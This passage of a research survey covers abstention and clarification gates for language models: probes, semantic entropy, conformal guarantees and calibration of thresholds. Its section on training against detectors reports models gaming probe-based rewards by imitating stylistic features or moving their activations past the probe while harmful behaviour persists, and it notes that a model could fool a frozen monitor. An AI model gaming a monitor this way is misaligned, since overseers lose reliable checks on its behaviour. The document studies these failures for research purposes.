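No single comparison covers all the methods. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* did not test repeated sampling, and Goloburda and colleagues did not test probes. The results suggest a system could combine methods, using sampling for facts the model has only partly learned and a probe for flaws it consistently misses in its answers. Most scores need some labelled questions to set a threshold, even if the score requires no training.

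| Method | What it detects | Access and labels | Cost per query | Transfer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | Problems that the model can recognise when told to look | The prompt; no labels | A few extra tokens | Works with any question, but the effect varies by model and ground | The model ignores it, or disputes sound questions too |
| Stated confidence | Readiness to answer, and some gaps in knowledge | The prompt; some labels for a threshold | One short extra reply | Varies with the model and the wording | High confidence in an answer to a flawed question |
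| Token probabilities | Hesitation over the next words | Token probabilities; some labels for a threshold | Almost none | Useful for wrong answers; near chance on false premises | A fluent answer to a flawed question |
| Agreement among samples | Answers that change between attempts | Repeated queries; some labels for a threshold | Often 5 to 10 answers | Needs no training, but works poorly when details are missing | The same invention every time |
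| Semantic entropy | Answers whose meaning changes | Repeated queries and a model to compare meanings; some labels for a threshold | Often 5 to 10 answers, plus the comparisons | Stable across models on factual questions; poor on shared misconceptions | The same invention every time, or many valid answers |
| Training to abstain | The kinds of question that the training rewards cover | Ability to change the model; often thousands of labelled questions | None, after costly training | Good on similar questions; uncertain elsewhere | Declining questions it could answer |
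| Probe or direction | The ground in its training data | Hidden states; usually hundreds of labelled questions | Very little; can run before the answer | Usually good within a ground; unreliable across grounds | Reading wording, difficulty or the coming response instead |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | A property that one learned direction tracks | Hidden states and a trained autoencoder; labels to choose the feature | One pass through the autoencoder | Hard to predict from the original dataset | The search picks the wrong feature |

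## Can an internal signal reliably decide when to decline?

To use a detector's score, someone has to choose the threshold above which the system declines or asks a question. AUROC is of little help in choosing that threshold, because it does not account for how harmful each kind of mistake is or how common unanswerable questions are.

### From a score to a gate

Developers usually begin by calibrating the score, which means converting it into a probability. Among questions to which a calibrated detector gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be unanswerable. A common method is Platt scaling, which converts a raw score s into

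p = 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B))

The developer fits the two constants A and B on labelled questions that the probe did not see in training. As long as A is positive, calibration keeps the questions in the same order, so it does not change how well the detector tells them apart, as measured by AUROC.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that answering an unanswerable question costs W, declining an answerable one costs D, and the model answers every answerable question correctly. Answering then costs p × W on average and declining costs (1 − p) × D, so the system should decline when

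p > D / (W + D)

The threshold for declining is 0.2 if an invented answer is four times as bad as a needless refusal, and 0.8 if the needless refusal is four times as bad.

The results also depend on how common unanswerable questions are. The table compares two gates on 1,000 queries, of which 50 are unanswerable.

| Gate | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Share of refusals that are right |
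|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 10% false alarms | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% |
| 60% recall, 1% false alarms | 30 of 50 | about 10 of 950 | 76% |

The more sensitive gate lets only 5 unanswerable questions through, but it mistakenly refuses 95 answerable ones, which make up about two-thirds of its refusals. The stricter gate lets 20 unanswerable questions through and seldom refuses an answerable one. Some of the 95 mistaken refusals may do no harm, because the model would have answered some of those questions wrongly anyway.

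Most datasets in this field are about half unanswerable, and on such a set 90% of the first gate's refusals would be right. Probabilities calibrated on a balanced set will also be too high if unanswerable questions are rarer in actual use. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 when the two kinds of question are equally common. If only 1 query in 20 is unanswerable, the odds fall to 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. To decline only when a question is more likely than not to be unanswerable, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95. This correction needs no new labels, but it requires a good estimate of how often users ask unanswerable questions.

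### Aiming for a fixed error rate

A developer may instead want to limit errors, for example to 10% of the answers a system gives. The usual procedure is to find the most permissive threshold that meets the limit on a set of calibration questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for predicting wrong answers to trivia and medical questions, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

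Scores based on entropy often missed low error-rate targets. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the actual error rate stayed well above such targets. This happens because a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time it is asked, so semantic entropy is zero for many wrong answers as well as many right ones. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 80 of those are wrong. No threshold can separate the 80 from the other 320, so the lowest error rate the system can reach without declining everything is 20%.

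A signal can have a respectable AUROC and still fail to flag many wrong answers. In Qwen3 4B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 on trivia questions, although many of the wrong answers had an entropy near zero. Phillips and colleagues combined entropy with a probe trained to predict correctness, which gave different scores to answers with the same entropy. The combination generally brought error rates closer to their targets, but adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help on MedicalQA, the hardest of the three datasets.

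### Statistical guarantees

Conformal abstention puts this kind of procedure on a firmer mathematical footing. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. Run the model on n calibration questions with known answers. For each, record an uncertainty score and whether the model was right.
2. Choose the share of questions the system should answer, 1 − α.
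3. Sort the calibration scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Answer a new question only if its score is no higher than the threshold.

The chance that the system answers a new question is then at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The more useful guarantee concerns the answers it gives:

P(correct, given that the system answers) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

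Here c is the number of calibration questions the model answered correctly, and 1 − β is roughly the share of those answers that pass the threshold.

Suppose there are 999 calibration questions, the model gets about half of them right, and the system answers 60% of questions. If the threshold keeps 80% of the correct answers, the guarantee is 0.8 / 0.601 × 0.5, or 67%. A score unrelated to correctness would keep only 60% of them, for a guarantee of 50%, the same as the model's ordinary accuracy. Even a perfect score could not guarantee more than 83%, because the system answers 60% of questions and the model gets only about half right.

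Xu and colleagues use a model's internal activity to adjust its confidence score. They measure how much the feed-forward blocks, which seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge, contribute to the hidden state and how far they rotate it. They also measure how well the change lines up with the main direction of the hidden states. Across six datasets, an average of 25% of the answers their system gave were wrong, a smaller share than with the alternatives they tested.

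The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means the new question comes from the same population as the calibration questions. Calibrating on trivia therefore gives no guarantee for medical questions. The proof also treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy, which is only approximately right for a finite sample.

An average over all questions can also hide complete failure on one kind. If 5% of queries have false premises and the system answers every one of them, it can still meet a target of 90% correct answers by getting 95% of the others right. To control errors on false premises, a developer would need a separate calibration set for those queries and a way to identify them.

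A guarantee's usefulness also depends on which error it limits. An earlier method that Xu and colleagues discuss limits the chance that a system both answers and is wrong. If that limit is 5% and the system answers only one question in ten, half of its answers could be wrong. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that keeps adjusting as questions arrive. It controls the rate of hallucination among answers even under adversarial conditions, but it needs some feedback on how the system is doing.

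### A gate on single questions

Kamiński and colleagues tested whether a gate built from a probe improves a model's responses. They used 2,368 questions from SUM, UMWP, SQuAD and SelfAware, half of them unanswerable, and four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They gated each kind of question with a probe trained only on the other kinds. They calibrated the probe with Platt scaling, and the gate declined a question whenever the probability that it was unanswerable reached 0.5. A response counted as correct if it declined an unanswerable question or gave the right answer to an answerable one.

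| Correct responses | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Probe gate | 0.589 | 0.525 | 0.609 | 0.515 |
| One-line prompt to abstain | 0.636 | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.582 |

The gate scored 0.15 to 0.21 higher than the plain model but 0.05 to 0.09 lower than the prompt. The gain over the plain model is less impressive than it looks, because declining every question would score 0.5, and the gate scored barely higher than that for Granite and Ministral.

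The probes' thresholds were the main problem. The probes transferred only partly between grounds, but they still ranked questions better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset tested for Qwen and Granite. In those two models, however, the gate declined 94% to 99% of the mathematics questions and none of the SQuAD questions, because the scores of a whole dataset had shifted to one side of the threshold, as in the earlier two-number example.

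No single threshold fixed this. At 0.5, the Qwen gate declined 86% of the unanswerable questions but also 64% of the answerable ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowered those rates to 78% and 48%, but the overall score rose only to 0.603, below the prompt's 0.636. Granite scored best, at 0.549, with thresholds around 0.2 to 0.3. A threshold computed in advance from assumed costs did not help either.

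In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues applied their direction to new datasets using a threshold that needs no labels. They scored a sample of questions from the new dataset and declined every question that scored above the sample's median. This worked well because exactly half of the questions in their datasets were unanswerable. If only 50 of 1,000 queries were unanswerable, the same rule would decline 500 of them, and at least 450 of those refusals would be wrong. To choose a more suitable percentile, a developer would need to know how common unanswerable questions are.

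### A gate in conversation

In a conversation, a system that declines to answer can ask for the missing information. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one detail at a time. The tasks are school mathematics problems, short Python functions and sentences to write from data. Each of the 1,661 user turns has a label showing whether the model has enough information yet.

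Probes trained on single questions did not transfer well to multi-turn conversations. At the middle and late layers, where these probes otherwise work best, their AUROCs were between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models. Probes at the first one or two layers did better, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85, but part of that signal came from surface features of the text. Even the best of these probes classified the information as sufficient too early in 74% to 98% of conversations, usually by one or two turns.

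Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached AUROCs of about 0.93, mostly because later turns are more likely to be answerable. When the researchers compared only turns at the same position, the AUROC fell to 0.76–0.86. A classifier that saw only the words of the user's messages did about as well, so the probes may not have picked up anything beyond the text.

The researchers then built a gate from these probes and tested it only on conversations that its probe had not been trained on. When the gate fired, the model received an added instruction to ask for the most important missing detail. A simulated user then either gave one unrevealed detail word for word or said there were no more.

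In one example conversation, Qwen3.5-9B is asked how much Maria raises if she bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter and sells the rest for $2 each.

| User's message | Gate's probability that information is missing | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| There are 6 trays | 0.995 | Asked how many muffins are on each tray |
| Each tray holds 12 | 0.793 | Asked for the price |
| Each muffin sells for $2 | 0.345 | Answered $144, too early |
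| A quarter go to charity | 0.403 | Answered $108, correctly |

The fourth turn has a higher score than the third, even though only the third lacks a detail, so no threshold would have handled both correctly.

To measure the effect of such errors, Kamiński and colleagues compared the probe with three other gates. An oracle gate uses the true labels. A random gate triggers questions as often as the probe gate but at random times. A position gate triggers questions until the user has revealed every scripted detail, including inessential ones, which requires access to the script. The table gives the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

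| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
| Restating all the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
| Random gate | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Oracle gate | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
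| Position gate | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |

Information was missing on 74% to 88% of the turns where the probe gate triggered a question, compared with 54% to 58% for the random gate, and the probe gate led to success much more often. But it clearly beat the plain model only for Granite and Gemma, and it did worse than the plain model for Qwen. Restating the user's messages worked at least as well as the probe gate in every model, and scored 14 points higher in two of them.

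Better detection would have changed little, since the oracle gate was at most 8 points ahead of the probe gate. For Qwen, even the oracle gate did worse than the plain model. The larger problem was the models' questions. In 62% to 77% of conversations with the probe gate, the model asked at least one question that none of the remaining details could answer. The position gate's results suggest that more persistent questioning would help.

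The test may also understate the value of detection. Conversations with a premature answer succeeded about as often as the others, because the remaining details arrived anyway and the model revised its answer. A real user might have accepted the $144 answer and ended the conversation. Even so, Kamiński and colleagues advise against using their gates as a safeguard, because simple prompts did as well or better.

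### Medicine and document search

A gate looks much more successful in *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested medical questions. The researchers had a language model such as GPT-4o make clear exam questions vague by leaving out clinical details, using broader terms or adding mild contradictions. Human reviewers approved more than 95% of the rewrites. The researchers then trained a linear probe for each of four open models to tell the clear and vague versions apart. On questions from a different medical dataset, the probes still had AUROCs between 0.86 and almost 1.

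In the gate test, the system asked for clarification if the probe's score exceeded 0.5, and the researchers simulated the user's reply by substituting the original clear question. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points across models and datasets, with individual gains of 5 to 17.5 points. The probe added almost no delay. Responses took a little over a second, compared with 10 to 26 seconds for semantic entropy.

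But every question in the accuracy test was one of the vague rewrites. A gate that always asked for clarification would have done at least about as well, so the test does not show how often this gate would ask for clarification of questions that were already clear. The simulated reply was also ideal, because it restored everything the rewrite had removed. The probe may partly respond to the style in which a language model writes vague questions, and a classifier given only the words could test for this. The probe also cannot detect when a clearly worded question rests on a false medical belief.

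In medicine, a gate also has to choose how to decline. A missing test result may call for a question to the patient, while a difficult case with complete information may need a doctor. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave models from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families 200 clinical cases with incomplete evidence. It found that a single "abstain" option hides this difference, but that offering both options was not enough to make the models choose well between them. A probe trained only on answerable and unanswerable questions would not distinguish these cases either.

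Internal signals may be easier to use for checking text that already exists. *Reverse Probing* (2026) fed finished clinical summaries into an unchanged language model and trained a classifier on its internal states to flag unsupported content. Because the model did not have to generate anything, the check took under 20 minutes instead of 7 to 8 hours. A reviewer can also ignore a false alarm, but when the signal decides whether the model answers, a false alarm leaves the user without an answer.

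Systems that search documents before answering may also retrieve a passage that supports a wrong answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions with different passages. When prompted to abstain, the models answered at most 3% of questions if the answer was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% if a fluent passage supported a wrong answer. Adding step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

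These figures describe prompts, but a probe trained to detect missing answers could fail in the same way. A misleading passage contains an answer to the question, so a probe that works correctly would let the wrong answer through. Catching the error would require a different signal, one that detects whether the passage is false.

Direct tests of such gates on AI agents that use tools seem to be lacking. The closest is *What Am I Missing?* (2026), in which a model works on mathematics problems and a probe on its hidden states estimates how likely it is to succeed. When the estimate is low, the model asks a teacher model a question. The probe's estimates were reasonably calibrated, but asking a teacher for help with a solvable problem is very different from deciding whether to delete a file when the instructions are incomplete.

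### When the model changes

Altering a model's hidden states for other reasons can also damage the signal a gate depends on. Luo, He and colleagues added a small network that edits the hidden states at three middle layers to improve reasoning. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 51% to 73% on a task that asks which of two explanations is more plausible. But the edits also changed the hidden state used to compute the score for their abstention direction. The direction's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.836 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset they had not used to build it.

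One solution is to run the model twice, with the edits for the answer and without them for the abstention score. To avoid the extra cost, the researchers trained a second small network to reconstruct the unedited hidden state from the edited one:

minimise ‖M(h_edited) − h_unedited‖²

Training the repair network M requires only pairs of hidden states from the same text, with no labels for answerability. The repair raised the AUROC on HellaSwag to 0.888, recovering 63% of the drop. On SQuAD, where people had labelled the questions, edits lowered the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.782, and the repair raised it to 0.811. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the drop on HellaSwag was only 0.016 before the repair.

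The complete system answers and abstains in a single run. On the explanation task, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of correct responses from 38% to 75%, the same as with two runs. The researchers made some of these items unanswerable by replacing the text with unrelated sentences, which is fairly easy to detect. In more realistic tests on four question-answering datasets, the system beat the original model in 31 of 36 combinations of model size, editing method and dataset. All five exceptions came from a version of MuSiQue on which the original models already abstained, and the edits removed that behavior.

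Ordinary training can do more damage. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes on a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A simple linear map between the old and new hidden states restored the probes in all nine cases, again without labels, so the information was still there. A developer who updates a model therefore has to realign the gate and should retest its threshold, because the gate could otherwise stop working without any visible sign.

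### Training a model against a detector

Instead of using a detector to decide when a model should decline, a developer can train the model by rewarding responses that the detector scores well. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes the risk, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. The model may learn to score well without improving its behaviour, and the detector would then no longer be reliable.

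In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested one probe both as a signal for when to answer and as a training reward. They used a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, where a program can check every answer. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.98. When the system answered only the half of cases with the highest scores, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 55% for a single attempt at every puzzle. But when the researchers used the same probe as the training reward, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. The model had learned to imitate stylistic features that correlated with correct answers. Multiplying the probe's score by the result of the program's check prevented this drop, because wrong answers then received almost no reward, even when the probe scored them highly.

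Refitting the probe during training also helps. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training that pushes a model's activations to the safe side of a probe. With a fixed probe, the activations crossed the boundary but the harmful behaviour remained. When the researchers kept refitting the probe, behaviour improved. The honesty score of Qwen3-14B under pressure to lie rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Newly trained probes could still detect dishonesty afterwards, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99.

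As a side effect of the same method, the models rarely refused harmful requests openly. Instead, they changed the subject or produced broken text, because the probe's score does not specify what a good response looks like. This would be a serious flaw in a model trained to abstain, since a user who leaves out a quantity needs to be told which one is missing.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, avoided some of these problems by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the model. Training can change what the model writes but not how the copy represents that text. One pair of probes finds factual claims in a response and estimates whether they are false. The model then keeps, corrects or retracts each doubtful claim, and another pair of probes scores the result.

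With the full system running, Gemma 3 12B made 58% fewer false claims. Only about 10 of those 58 points came from the model becoming more accurate. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the text, which kept later sentences from building on an error, and the remaining 13 came from fixing individual claims. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes whenever the model is in use. With the same monitoring and corrections, the untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims.

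Goodfire's web article *Features as Rewards* reports that training cost about $2,500 and that the original probes worked equally well on the trained model. The probe result seems to conflict with the rapid decay in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, but the Goodfire model was trained for only about 360 steps. The frozen copy also blocks only one way of cheating, since a model could still learn to write false claims in a style that the copy represents as true.

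None of these experiments used a detector of unanswerable questions as the reward. Such a detector usually scores the question before the model responds, so its score alone cannot show whether the response was good. A developer could use the detector to decide when to reward abstention, but every false alarm would then train the model to decline a question it could have answered.

### Who can use these signals

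Anyone who runs an open model can use its hidden states to decide when it should decline to answer, but customers of closed models have to rely on prompts, repeated sampling or whatever the developer has built in. The developer of a closed model can also use internal signals, but outsiders can't directly check how well they work.

A customer could use an open model to screen questions for a closed one. This seems reasonable when the fault is in the question or the passage, because a detail such as Eric's score is missing whichever model is given the problem. It would work less well for questions about obscure facts, which the closed model may get right even if the open one can't.
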